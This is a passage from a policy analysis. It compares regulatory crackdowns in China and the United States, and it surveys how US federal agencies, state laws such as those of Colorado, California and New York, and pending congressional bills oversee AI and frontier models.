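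The CAC, the internet regulator, had reportedly urged Didi to complete a security review before selling shares in New York. Didi went ahead, and two days after its debut in June 2021 the CAC announced its own review. It then ordered app stores to remove Didi's app. The CAC's decision a year later listed 16 violations, the earliest from June 2015, according to the translation in DigiChina's *Chinese Authorities Announce $1.2B Fine in DiDi Case, Describe 'Despicable' Data Abuses* (2022). The CAC kept some other findings secret, citing national security.

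Didi's case only partly fits the definition of a discretionary crackdown, because two of the three main laws took effect after the review began. One of them allowed fines of up to 5% of annual revenue, and Didi's fine was more than 4%, according to Morgan Lewis' *Cyberspace Administration of China Issues Statement on Didi's $1.2B Fines* (2022). The CAC said in response that Didi had kept breaking the new laws after they took effect.

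### Why regulators did too little and then too much

Zhang traces both the leniency and the crackdown to China's political hierarchy. Top leaders have great power but know little about particular industries, so they depend on regulators for information. Regulators' careers depend on their superiors, so while the leaders favour growth, regulators avoid strict enforcement and are slow to report problems that might make the policy look bad. Each agency also protects its own field and gives little thought to the wider effects of its decisions.

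Companies take advantage of this. They hire former officials, let politically connected investors buy in early, and appeal to whichever agency has something to gain from them. Censorship makes it hard for consumers and workers to complain, so problems grow until news of a crisis reaches top leaders. The leaders then signal that they want action. Regulators compete to show loyalty and expand their powers, and courts rarely restrain them.

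The agencies' behaviour after the signal fits this account. SAMR's antitrust bureau reportedly planned to grow from about 40 officials to 150. The central bank drafted guidelines that mentioned breaking up payment companies, although it had no power to enforce the Anti-Monopoly Law. Gersen found only mixed support for the idea that agencies always want more power. One reason, under Zhang's model, may be that the same agency avoids responsibility while its superiors disapprove of enforcement and seeks it once they approve.

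Zhang thinks Ma's speech led regulators to report Ant to the top leaders, but that they were genuinely worried about financial stability. Many Western news reports instead presented the crackdown as punishment for the speech. The central bank had already been working on stricter rules, which supports Zhang's view. The later campaign against food delivery and ride-hailing had much less to do with financial stability, so this worry explains it less well.

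Divided authority does not explain the timing well either. Three agencies shared antitrust enforcement until China merged their work into SAMR in 2018, as Yeo (2025) notes in a review of Zhang's later book, *High Wire*. But leniency continued for two more years. Yeo adds that rivalries persisted inside SAMR, so the merger may have changed less than it seemed.

The government signalled an easing in early 2022, about 18 months after the crackdown began. By then Alibaba had lost over 75% of its market value, though Covid lockdowns and the threat of removal from American stock exchanges also hurt Chinese shares. Zhang's model also covers this third phase, because leaders learn about a crackdown's side effects as slowly as they learned about the original problems.

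The evidence for the model consists mostly of case histories. Yan (2025), reviewing *High Wire*, regrets that Zhang made little use of the more than 1,000 court judgments she had collected. Even if the model fits the events it was meant to explain, it still needs testing on other industries, including ones where problems built up and no crackdown followed.

### How much did vague law add?

Vague law cannot explain the timing of the crackdown, because the ban that SAMR used against Alibaba had been in force since 2008. The wording was open to interpretation, since according to Mondaq it prohibits a dominant firm from restricting its trading partners' dealings "without justifying reasons". But Alibaba had more than half the market and punished merchants who used rival platforms, so it would have been a strong target under a narrower law too.

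Broad powers mattered more to the severity of the punishment. Regulators could choose which law to apply, and Oxford Law Blogs (2021) suggests that SAMR chose the Anti-Monopoly Law because it carried the heaviest fines. That law allowed fines of 1% to 10% of annual sales (TechNode, 2021), or about 4.6 billion to 45.6 billion yuan for Alibaba.

In the same campaign, SAMR began penalising companies for unreported mergers, including some of the same companies. Although the political signal was the same, the law capped the fine for each merger at 500,000 yuan, which kept the penalties small. SAMR also did not unwind any of the past deals it penalised.

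Legal uncertainty also helped the problems grow. No regulator was clearly in charge of websites that matched small lenders with borrowers, and the number of these sites rose from 50 in 2011 to 2,595 in 2015. One of the largest, Ezubao, turned out to be a fraud that took almost 50 billion yuan from more than 900,000 people. By late 2020 regulators had closed nearly the whole industry. The uncertainty came more from a gap in jurisdiction than from a vague term, but it similarly let officials wait until the problem was too big to handle gradually.

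Lucero's idea of "strategic ambiguity", that vague wording serves the central government, is therefore compatible with Zhang's account. Hierarchy is the better explanation for when officials act, and broad powers for how far they can go.

### Closing factories that obeyed the law

China's pollution campaigns show that crackdowns can happen even without vague rules. Denise van der Kamp's *Clean Air at What Cost?* (2023) begins with Linyi, a city in Shandong Province where inspectors had found major violations at 13 of the 15 largest companies. In February 2015 the environment ministry summoned the mayor. Five days later, city leaders ordered 57 of the largest factories to stop production, even though regulators had confirmed that some of them were obeying the law. Authorities cut off electricity to an entire industrial park at midnight. They later ordered another 412 factories to reduce output.

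A senior local official estimated that these measures eliminated 60,000 jobs and caused defaults on 100 billion yuan of loans. Fine-particle pollution fell by 25% between January and May. If that is a direct comparison of the two months, some of the fall was probably seasonal, because northern Chinese cities burn less coal for heating in spring.

Van der Kamp calls this "blunt force regulation", meaning sudden, coercive restrictions that apply to firms whether or not they comply. From 2010 to 2015, authorities imposed production cuts or closures on highly polluting industries in 269 of China's 287 prefecture-level cities. Van der Kamp finds that these measures reduced pollution more than conventional regulation did.

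The explanation is that central leaders struggle to control local officials, who often protect polluters that provide jobs and taxes. Leaders in Beijing cannot easily check whether a local regulator is enforcing emission limits properly at hundreds of factories. They can much more easily check whether the factories are shut. In *Blunt Force Regulation and Bureaucratic Control* (2023), van der Kamp argues that the closures were meant to scare officials into obeying orders, more than to scare polluters. Central leaders were taking discretion away from local officials who had used it to avoid enforcing the limits.

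Local governments may also close factories because they lack money, since closing a factory is cheaper than monitoring it. Van der Kamp accepted part of this argument in Goron's interview *Clean Air at What Cost?* (2023). Van der Kamp also reported that one official saw another advantage in closing every factory, because nobody then asks which official allowed the pollution, as superiors do when inspectors catch a single factory. Van der Kamp still thinks central orders are essential to the explanation, because closures cost local governments too much for them to choose closures freely.

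Closing compliant factories also gives firms less reason to comply, since the authorities may close them anyway. After one crackdown, a factory owner in southern China refused to move to a "cleaner" industrial park, doubting that the move would make the factory clean enough for the government. Output in polluting industries often recovered within months of a campaign's end.

Van der Kamp found similar campaigns in India, the Philippines and the United Kingdom, so they do not require an authoritarian government. They tend to be harsher and last longer in China because its leaders can suppress opposition.

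### Crypto lawsuits under a 1946 test

Zhang expects such swings to be slower in the United States because regulators there face elections and frequent lawsuits. The SEC's campaign against cryptocurrency companies developed over years, but a change of president ended much of it before the courts had settled the main legal question.

The SEC regulates securities, which include shares, bonds and "investment contracts". The statute does not define the last term. In *SEC v. W. J. Howey Co.* (1946), a case about the sale of plots in a Florida orange grove, the Supreme Court defined it as an investment of money in a common enterprise with profits expected from other people's efforts. Whether a crypto token fits this test can depend on how the seller promoted it and what buyers expected.

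The SEC warned in 2017 that the test could cover tokens, and at first it mostly pursued the companies that issued them. In 2021 it allowed Coinbase, the largest American crypto exchange, to list its own shares. In June 2023 it sued Coinbase for running an unregistered securities exchange, a day after suing Binance, the world's largest crypto exchange.

Gary Gensler, who then chaired the SEC, argued that most tokens were securities, that the law was clear and that companies were choosing to ignore it. When the SEC allows a company to sell shares, it is not approving the company's business. The collapse of the exchange FTX in November 2022, which left customers short of billions of dollars, also gave the SEC good reason to act. Coinbase replied that it had asked the SEC in 2022 to write rules for crypto, and that the SEC had sued it instead. In January 2025 an appeals court held that the SEC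 had not adequately explained its refusal to write them.

Judges disagreed about the test too. In July 2023 one federal judge in Manhattan ruled that Ripple had broken the law by selling its tokens directly to institutions, but not by selling them to the public through exchanges. Less than three weeks later, another judge in the same court rejected that distinction in a different case. Vagueness mattered more here than in Alibaba's case, because a company could study the law carefully and still not know which side would win.

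During the 2024 election campaign, Donald Trump promised to support the crypto industry. In February 2025, a month after he took office, the SEC dropped its case against Coinbase, which had lasted 20 months without a final judgment. In May it dropped its case against Binance. The SEC said the Coinbase decision reflected a new approach to crypto, not its view of the case's merits. The statute and the *Howey* test had not changed. Supporters saw the end of an unfair campaign against the industry. Critics pointed to the industry's large political donations and the Trump family's own crypto businesses.

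Shared jurisdiction added to the confusion. The CFTC has treated bitcoin as a commodity since 2015. In March 2023 it sued Binance, describing ether, the second-largest cryptocurrency, as a commodity. That same month, New York's attorney general argued in another case that ether was a security.

Congress has settled only part of the question. A 2025 law gave banking regulators most of the responsibility for regulating stablecoins, tokens that aim to keep a fixed value. A broader bill, the CLARITY Act, passed the House in July 2025. According to Amendment's *Digital Asset Market Clarity Act of 2025*, it would divide tokens between the SEC and the CFTC and let a token move from the SEC to the CFTC once its blockchain is "mature". A year later, PYMNTS's *Crypto Market Regulation Is Running Out of Time at the Finish Line* (2026) reported that jurisdiction was still politically central to the negotiations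 and that time to pass the bill was running out.

Without such a law, the older division remains. The SEC regulates tokens that are securities or that companies sell as part of an investment contract. The CFTC regulates crypto derivatives and can pursue fraud in the underlying commodities, but it has no general power to license exchanges where people buy and sell the tokens themselves. Paul Atkins, who now chairs the SEC, said in November 2025 that most tokens were not themselves securities. On that view, the SEC regulates much less of the market than it claimed to under Gensler, but a later chair could take a broader view again, as far as the courts allow.

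### Pressure on banks to drop customers

Bank regulators can influence firms they do not regulate by warning banks about them. Federal law lets regulators act against an "unsafe or unsound" banking practice but does not define the phrase. When Congress was expanding these powers in 1966, the official in charge of savings and loan regulation offered to define it as conduct that is contrary to generally accepted standards of prudent operation and might cause abnormal risk or loss. Congress left that definition out of the statute, which is fairly good evidence that the ambiguity was deliberate.

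"Reputation risk", the danger that bad publicity will hurt a bank, came from regulators' own guidance. An examiner can suggest that a certain kind of customer creates this risk, and the bank may drop the customer rather than risk a worse rating. Examination records are confidential, so the customer may never learn why the bank closed the account and has little evidence to take to court.

Payday lenders, which make small, expensive, short-term loans, said they faced a sudden crackdown under Operation Choke Point. In this operation, which began in 2013, the Justice Department investigated banks that processed payments for merchants suspected of fraud. The FDIC had separately published a list of higher-risk merchants, including payday lenders and gun sellers, and withdrew the list in 2014. The FDIC's inspector general concluded that its role in the operation was inconsequential, but that the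 list had led some bankers to think the agency disapproved of those merchants. When the FDIC settled a lawsuit by payday lenders in 2019, it acknowledged that some employees had acted inconsistently with its policies.

Crypto companies made a similar complaint after 2022. Documents released after a Coinbase-funded lawsuit showed that the FDIC had asked banks to pause or not start crypto activities. In January 2023 the federal bank regulators said that holding certain crypto assets was very likely to be inconsistent with safe and sound banking. Coinbase and others saw this as a coordinated effort to cut the industry off from banks.

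The regulators had reasons for caution. Silvergate, which specialised in banking crypto companies, lost about two-thirds of those companies' deposits in the last three months of 2022. The January statement also said that banks were "neither prohibited nor discouraged" from serving any class of customer. Many of the FDIC's letters concerned crypto products that banks themselves wanted to offer, and were not orders to close customers' accounts. Banks also drop customers because of money-laundering laws or because the accounts are unprofitable, so the number of closures does not show how many the regulators caused.

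Courts can review such pressure when it becomes public, but this can take years. In 2018 New York's financial regulator urged banks and insurers to consider the reputation risk of dealing with the National Rifle Association, a gun rights group. In 2024 the Supreme Court ruled unanimously that the group had plausibly alleged unconstitutional coercion.

Regulators narrowed both terms in 2025 and 2026. The OCC removed reputation risk from its examinations in March 2025. That October, the OCC and the FDIC proposed to bar their staff from criticising banks over reputation risk, or pressing banks to drop customers because of the customers' political or religious views or lawful business. They also proposed to define an unsafe or unsound practice mainly by how likely it is to materially harm a bank's finances or cause losses to the deposit insurance fund.

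Supporters of the proposal say it will make examiners concentrate on real financial dangers. Critics fear that examiners will have to wait until a bank's problems show up in its accounts. Silicon Valley Bank illustrates their concern, since management was the only component its examiners had rated 3 before it collapsed. The proposal does allow action over likely future harm, so its effect depends largely on how strong the evidence must be.

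The change also exposed banks to punishment for turning customers away. In August 2025 President Trump ordered regulators to find and penalise banks that had dropped customers for political or religious reasons. In December the OCC reported that the nine largest national banks had restricted services to some lawful industries between 2020 and 2023. Large banks have denied closing accounts for political reasons. If some were responding to pressure from examiners, they now risk penalties for doing what earlier officials seemed to want.

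### What do the cases have in common?

| Case | Broad terms | Tolerated violations | Political signal | Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Partly | Yes, for about five years | From top leaders | Available but unused |
| Factory closures | No, many limits were clear | Yes | From central government | Weak |
| Crypto exchanges | Yes | Disputed | New leadership at the SEC | Active but slow |
| Bank customers | Yes | Mostly no, since many customers were lawful | Less clear | Slow, and hard to obtain |

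A political signal best explains the timing in China, and it also explains why the SEC abandoned its cases so quickly. Signals have less effect where the law leaves officials little that they can change, as the low cap on merger fines showed. Broad legal terms matter most when nobody can be sure who is breaking the law, as with crypto. If violations are obvious and widespread, officials can choose when to act even under a precise rule.

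When officials tolerate violations for a long time, a crackdown becomes easier because they have many violators to choose from. Firms that complied also have a fair complaint, since they may have lost business to violators. JD.com had reported Alibaba's conduct five years before SAMR opened its investigation.

The right to go to court helps only firms that have the money to sue and can risk angering their regulator. Alibaba had much more to lose from angering SAMR than from paying 4% of a year's sales, and a bank may feel the same about its examiner. Coinbase could fight because the SEC did not control the rest of its business, and because the company had enough money to keep going until the government changed.

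All of these cases attracted attention because enforcement changed abruptly. Broad terms and tolerated violations are also common where no crackdown follows, so these cases cannot show how likely a crackdown is. Estimating that would require following many similar laws over time, including those whose violations officials continued to tolerate.

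## Who oversees AI in the United States, and under what mandates?

No American law gives a single agency general power over AI. Federal agencies regulate it where an older law covers the product, the firm using it or the seller's claims about it. Several states have passed their own AI laws. The President has tried to stop these laws, and Congress may override or build on them.

### Older laws applied to AI

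The table lists the main federal bodies that can reach AI.

| Body | Term that carries its power | What it did in 2025 and 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | "Unfair or deceptive" acts or practices | Ordered seven companies to explain how they assess companion chatbots' effects on children; cancelled an order against an AI writing tool |
| Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) | "Unfair, deceptive, or abusive" practices; "specific reasons" for refusing credit | Withdrew guidance on algorithmic scores in hiring; proposed to end liability for lending practices with unintended discriminatory effects |
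| Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) | Hiring tests with unequal effects must be "consistent with business necessity" | Took down its AI guidance; told staff to close complaints based only on unequal effects |
| Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | "Reasonable assurance" that a medical device is safe and effective | Widened the range of health software it leaves alone |
| National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) | "Unreasonable risk" of accidents | Investigated Tesla's driving software over red lights and Waymo's over stopped school buses |
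| Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | Misleading statements about "material" facts | Sued a founder who credited AI with contractors' work; withdrew proposed limits on brokers' use of predictive software |
| Federal Communications Commission (FCC) | Calls using an "artificial or prerecorded voice" | Kept a 2024 ruling that this covers AI-cloned voices |

Almost all of these terms are standards, and none was written with AI in mind. One advantage is that NHTSA did not need a new statute to investigate software that runs red lights, because a car that does so may pose an unreasonable risk whether a person or software is driving.

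Some of these powers overlap. If a nonbank lender uses an AI model to turn down a loan, both the CFPB and the FTC can enforce the lender's duty to give specific reasons. In 2022 and 2023 the CFPB told lenders that a model's complexity did not excuse them from giving those reasons. In 2025 the administration tried to dismiss nearly 90% of the bureau's staff. Courts delayed the dismissals, but a lender could still reasonably conclude that the bureau had become much less likely to sue.

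Even a single agency can quickly change how it interprets a broad term. In 2024 the FTC alleged that Rytr's AI writing tool, which could produce detailed product reviews from a few words of input, gave users the means to deceive shoppers. Rytr agreed to stop offering the review feature. In December 2025, under new leadership but with the statute unchanged, the FTC cancelled the resulting order, saying that the original complaint had not shown a violation and that the order burdened innovation.

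When an agency stops enforcing a law, others, including private plaintiffs, may still enforce it. Derek Mobley, a job applicant, is suing Workday, whose software screens candidates for employers. In May 2025 a federal judge allowed his age discrimination claim to proceed on behalf of other applicants over 40. The EEOC supported Mobley's case in 2024, and its later retreat from complaints about unequal effects did not end the lawsuit.

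### The gap around frontier models

These laws work least well for the most capable general-purpose systems, known as frontier models. A developer might train a model that can help attack a power grid, keep it for internal use and make no false claims about it. No investor would be misled, and no patient or car would be involved, so the laws covering those areas would give regulators little basis to act. The FTC could argue that the developer's conduct was unfair because it was likely to injure consumers, but that would stretch the meaning of "unfair" a long way, and the outcome would be uncertain.

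The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body with the most relevant expertise, has relied mainly on cooperation, testing models that companies agree to share. It began under President Biden as the AI Safety Institute and took its present name in 2025, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026).

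President Trump extended this approach in 2026. In June he signed an order that set up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models, and on 29 September he signed another alongside an industry accord. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) describes the September announcement as a sign that the administration preferred working with AI companies to regulating them. On 3 December the chairs of the President's AI task force and company leaders set the first deadlines under the accord. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the companies as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX. They are to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December, with control standards and board reviews to follow in January. The accord is nonbinding, according to the Semafor report quoted in *Trump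 AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (Political Wire, 2026), so a company that misses a deadline breaks no law.

A voluntary arrangement can still influence companies if the government holds other powers over them. *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026* (Mills, 2026) reports that in June the Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed export licences for two of its models after researchers found ways around their safeguards. If that account is right, the department used an old trade power to control models that the President's order had said would need no licence. The pressure on banks to drop certain customers worked similarly, because an agency that controls one thing a firm needs can influence much else that it does.

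### What *Trump v. Slaughter* changed

Congress gave some of these powers to commissions, assuming their members would have some independence from the White House. The FTC's statute let a President remove a commissioner only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office", and the Supreme Court had upheld that limit in *Humphrey's Executor* in 1935. President Trump dismissed Commissioner Rebecca Slaughter in 2025 without claiming such cause, and she sued.

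The Supreme Court ruled against Slaughter by 6 to 3 on 29 June 2026 and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*. *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) explains the majority's reasoning that the Constitution gives all executive power to the President, who must therefore be able to remove those who exercise it. The Court counted the FTC's powers to write binding regulations, decide cases and sue in federal court as executive. The ruling formally covers only FTC commissioners, but the report concludes that the President can now probably remove members of dozens of similar commissions at will.

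On the same day, in *Trump v. Cook*, the Court upheld the protection for governors of the Federal Reserve, citing the Fed's "distinct historical tradition". The three dissenters asked why only agencies that influence monetary policy should escape the rule. The exception means that the most independent federal regulator deals with AI mostly through the models banks use.

The ruling matters more for the FTC and EEOC than for the FDA and NHTSA, which belong to departments whose heads the President could already dismiss, or the CFPB, whose director lost similar protection from dismissal in 2020. Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) notes that Chief Justice Roberts named the Federal Reserve and certain courts as possible exceptions, but not agencies such as the EEOC.

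The case for having several of these agencies is weaker because the President can dismiss the heads of nearly all of them. A second agency may catch violations that the first misses, but not if the President tells both to ignore them. A Congress that distrusts the President, as in Farhang and Yaver's study, also gets less protection than it used to from dividing power among federal agencies.

Central control also has benefits. A President can end a dispute between two agencies by telling one to take the lead, and can stop them from making conflicting demands on the same company. But enforcement of several laws may then change all at once after an election or if the President changes course. China's crackdown on technology companies followed that pattern, with several agencies acting soon after a signal from the country's leaders. American agencies, however, have to defend their decisions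 in court more often than Chinese ones do.

The Court's decision probably confirmed a change that was already under way. In February 2025 the President had ordered independent agencies to submit their significant regulations for White House review, and the FTC cancelled the Rytr order six months before the Court ruled. But the FTC also demanded information about chatbots in September 2025, so presidential control does not necessarily mean less enforcement.

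Congress could respond by taking powers back, moving them to other agencies or requiring more than a bare majority of commissioners to approve a decision. The Congressional Research Service warns that such voting requirements could make an agency slow or unable to act. Justice Gorsuch said that a President would probably veto any bill that reduced these agencies' powers.

State attorneys general are now the main public enforcers whom a President cannot dismiss. Voters elect them in most states, and state legislatures give them their powers.

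### Colorado's duty of "reasonable care"

In 2024, Colorado passed the first broad state law on AI in consequential decisions. It covered systems that played a substantial part in decisions about things such as jobs, loans, housing and health care. The law required developers and the businesses using their systems to take "reasonable care" to protect people from "known or reasonably foreseeable" risks of algorithmic discrimination, including unintended unequal effects.

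The act did not define reasonable care, but it gave firms a partial safe harbour. If a firm carried out impact assessments, gave the required notices and met the act's other specific duties, a court would presume that it had used reasonable care unless the attorney general proved otherwise. This gave firms something close to a checklist for meeting the standard. Only the attorney general could enforce the act, so firms did not risk having several Colorado authorities or private plaintiffs interpret its standard differently.

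Governor Jared Polis signed the bill but asked legislators to improve it. In August 2025 they postponed its start from February to June 2026. In April 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the act, arguing among other things that it violated freedom of speech. The Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side. The department argued that the act violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection because it required firms to guard against unequal effects on different groups while exempting efforts to increase diversity.

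The state agreed to hold off enforcement, and in May legislators replaced the act before it took effect. The new version, due to take effect in January 2027, drops the general duty of reasonable care. Businesses will instead have to tell people when they use automated technology in an important decision, and explain the outcome if it is unfavorable to the person. The attorney general will still enforce the law.

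The replacement is closer to a rule, since it is easier to check whether a firm sent a notice than whether it was careful enough. It also requires less of firms, which could send every notice on time and still use a model that discriminates, although older civil rights laws would continue to apply. The legislature replaced the original duty before the court decided whether it was constitutional, so another state that copies the 2024 wording would have to litigate that question from the beginning.

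### California and New York regulate developers

California and New York regulate the companies that train frontier models, mainly by holding them to plans the developers write themselves. The two states' laws have similar core requirements for large developers, who must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it and report serious incidents.

| Law | Who receives incident reports | Who can sue | In force |
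|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Office of Emergency Services | Attorney general | Since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Attorney general | From January 2027 |

California's law applies its main duties to developers with annual revenue above $500 million whose models used more than 10²⁶ computing operations in training. Those thresholds are precise rules, but the law leaves developers much freedom over what their plans contain, so two companies could both comply while exercising very different levels of caution.

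The two laws will overlap for every large developer that operates in both states. California generally allows 15 days to report an incident and New York allows 72 hours, so a company will probably work to New York's deadline and send much the same report to both states, which is duplication more than conflict. California's law also provides for a federal regime by letting the state's Office of Emergency Services accept compliance with a suitable federal reporting requirement in place of its own.

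New York first passed a stricter version that would have banned releasing a model that created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". The governor negotiated amendments that removed the ban and brought the law closer to California's. As in Colorado, the duty that was dropped was the vaguest and most demanding one. Illinois has since enacted a frontier AI law, and the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the California, New York and Illinois laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

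### The executive order against state laws

AI companies have long asked Congress for preemption, in which federal law displaces state law. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that pursued a similar goal without Congress.

An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so this one directed federal officials to use powers they already had. As the order required, the attorney general set up an AI Litigation Task Force in January 2026 to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also directed the Commerce Department to list "onerous" state laws and withhold some broadband funding from the states that had them, and the FCC to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models that would override conflicting state laws. It is far from clear that a communications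 statute gives the FCC power over AI developers.

The order's most inventive use of a vague term was its instruction to the FTC to explain when the federal ban on deception preempts state laws that require AI models to alter "truthful outputs". The theory is that a state forces a developer to deceive its customers if it makes the developer adjust accurate results, for example to reduce unequal effects. But many states have had their own bans on deceptive practices for decades, and the FTC's statute does not expressly displace them.

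Colorado's law was the obvious test case because the order had criticised it by name. The Justice Department's intervention helped end the law's duty of reasonable care without winning a judgment. That may be enough for the administration, but it gives other states little guidance about which laws they may pass.

Courts have not always sided with challengers. In March 2026, in a separate case brought by xAI, a federal judge in California refused to suspend a law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. The refusal is not a final ruling, but it suggests that a disclosure law is easier to defend than one that tells developers how their models should behave, which gives states another reason to prefer the kind of law California and New York passed.

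### The June draft and three years of preemption

The first serious House proposal of 2026 would have displaced most of these laws. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released the 269-page Great American Artificial Intelligence Act as a discussion draft in June.

Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a draft bill that would have barred states for three years from "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. States could still regulate how people use or deploy AI. Large developers would have had to publish safety frameworks, submit to audits and report incidents, with penalties of up to $1 million a day. *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office, says the reports would go to both federal and state regulators, and that the Commerce Secretary could set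 minimum quality standards. State attorneys general would have kept the power to enforce the new national duties.

So the draft removed overlapping rules but kept overlapping enforcers. It also created a new dispute over whether a state law regulates the development of AI or its use. If a state required developers to test hiring software for bias before selling it, the developers would say the law regulated development, and the state would say it regulated use.

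Brad Carson, a former congressman who heads Americans for Responsible Innovation, objected that the bill turned a floor on state legislation into a federal ceiling. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) considered the bill the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed, but thought that, as written, it would do more harm than good because its preemption was so sweeping.

### The FRONTIER Act

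Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, in July. According to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), its preemption clause covered only catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. The sponsors aimed the clause at the California, New York and Illinois laws and left in place general laws and rules about the use of AI.

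The bill set precise thresholds but a much less precise benchmark for the largest developers. It applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and it defined a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable, material risk of at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, from certain kinds of incident. Outside assessors would have judged whether the largest developers achieved "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which the bill defined as enough mitigation for a model's anticipated benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk.

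That definition settles very little, because there is no agreed way to weigh faster drug discovery against a small chance of a lethal pandemic. A developer with an optimistic view of its own product could justify nearly any model. Korobkin's manufacturer had to make the same kind of calculation to decide whether waste disposal was "reasonable," but with far better data.

The outside assessors would be independent verification organisations, private bodies that the government would license and that each of the largest developers would have to hire. A developer could presumably choose among them. American banks have a similar choice of supervisor, and Rezende's results suggest that banks that switched got overly generous ratings. A verifier that depends on a few very large clients might have even more reason to be lenient than a bank supervisor. Evidently to guard against this, the bill would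 require the Government Accountability Office to report every year on the verifiers' independence. Revoking a few licences would deter leniency more than an annual report would.

Under the July bill, the federal attorney general and any state attorney general who opted in could seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. The bill named no lead authority, so in principle one incident could lead to dozens of cases, or each office could wait for another to pay for the lawsuit.

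The emergency powers were far more centralised. Only the Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90. The developer could demand a hearing at which the Secretary had to justify the order, and one federal court would hear any challenge. The bill made this process the "exclusive means" for any federal actor to restrict a frontier model on those grounds, which would have prevented competing orders from other agencies. However, an official might still have been able to restrict a model by giving a different reason, such as export control.

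The bill gave its regulator a large job but did little to establish the office. It created an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security in its definitions section. The LessWrong post *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* points out that the bill did not mention CAISI, which already does related work at Commerce. The department could have ended up with two AI safety offices and no law dividing the work between them.

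Trahan released a revision of the bill on 19 November. It provides for an Office of AI Security in the Commerce Department and preserves stronger state laws. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), the revision still has no binding federal safety standards, and Obernolte has not formally joined it. The July version offered companies relief from state law in exchange for federal duties. Without that relief, the bill has less to offer Republicans who mainly wanted one national set of rules.

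### The SAFE AI Act and other proposals

Also on 19 November, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the SAFE AI Act, and they released a draft text on 2 December. Maloy is a Republican, which makes this the only bipartisan bill among the current frontier proposals. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes civil penalties, incident reporting and an emergency power to stop dangerous models, and calls the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling" for the states.

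Hashim and colleagues consider this proposal the strongest. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used or released them. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release. Since the government would do the testing itself, developers could not choose a lenient verifier. CAISI could also require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow and to keep "meaningful human oversight", which could amount to a ban on fully automated AI research.

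CAISI would decide how much oversight is meaningful. The term could become a fairly clear rule if CAISI publishes specific requirements, or remain a standard if it judges each company separately. Either way, *Slaughter* means that a President could probably replace the officials making that decision, and CAISI is part of a department that already answers to the White House. The draft's other weakness is timing, since the emergency power would take effect almost at once but most of the remaining measures would not start for 18 months.

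| Proposal | Who would enforce it | Term left to later judgement | Effect on overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| June draft | State attorneys general, with federal standards from Commerce | "Specifically regulating the development" of a model | Removes state rules for three years, keeps state enforcers |
| FRONTIER Act, July | Federal and opted-in state attorneys general; Commerce in emergencies | "Acceptable levels" of risk mitigation | Removes some state rules, allows many enforcers |
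| FRONTIER Act, November | Office of AI Security in Commerce | Which state laws count as stronger | Adds a federal layer |
| SAFE AI Act | Commerce, through CAISI | "Meaningful human oversight" | Adds a federal layer |

A federal law that preserves "stronger" state laws may be hard to apply. A state law that requires incident reports sooner is plainly stricter. But a state law that defines an incident differently may cover only some of the events the federal law covers, along with others it doesn't, and a court would have to decide whether that made the state law stronger.

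Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would go further than either House bill in one respect, by requiring federal approval before a developer could release an advanced model. It would also rely on independent verifiers and leave stronger state laws in place, so states could add their own conditions. Buchanan and Yoon's model predicts that separate approvals of this kind deter more activity than a single approver would. Supporters of licensing might reply that it is meant to deter some activity when AI models are this dangerous.

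Other senators have taken the opposite approach to state law. In September, Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) described talks on a "duty of care", under which the Commerce Secretary could ask developers to prove they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported that the draft would override state AI laws. The draft would bring back something like the phrase that Colorado had just abandoned, but one federal official would interpret it.

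Congress has not settled on the Commerce Department, either. One Senate measure would have the FTC enforce disclosure duties (Gold, 2026, *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more*). A 2025 bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would put an evaluation programme in the Energy Department and bar developers from deploying advanced systems until they complied with it (Axios, 2025, *Hawley and Blumenthal unveil AI evaluation bill*). If Congress passed several of these bills without reconciling them, a developer could owe similar information to three federal bodies.

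None of these bills is likely to pass in its present form this year. Any that have not become law when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them in a House under Democratic control. Until one passes, frontier developers answer to the states under binding laws and to the White House under a voluntary accord.

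## How do the European Union, Britain, South Korea and China divide AI oversight?

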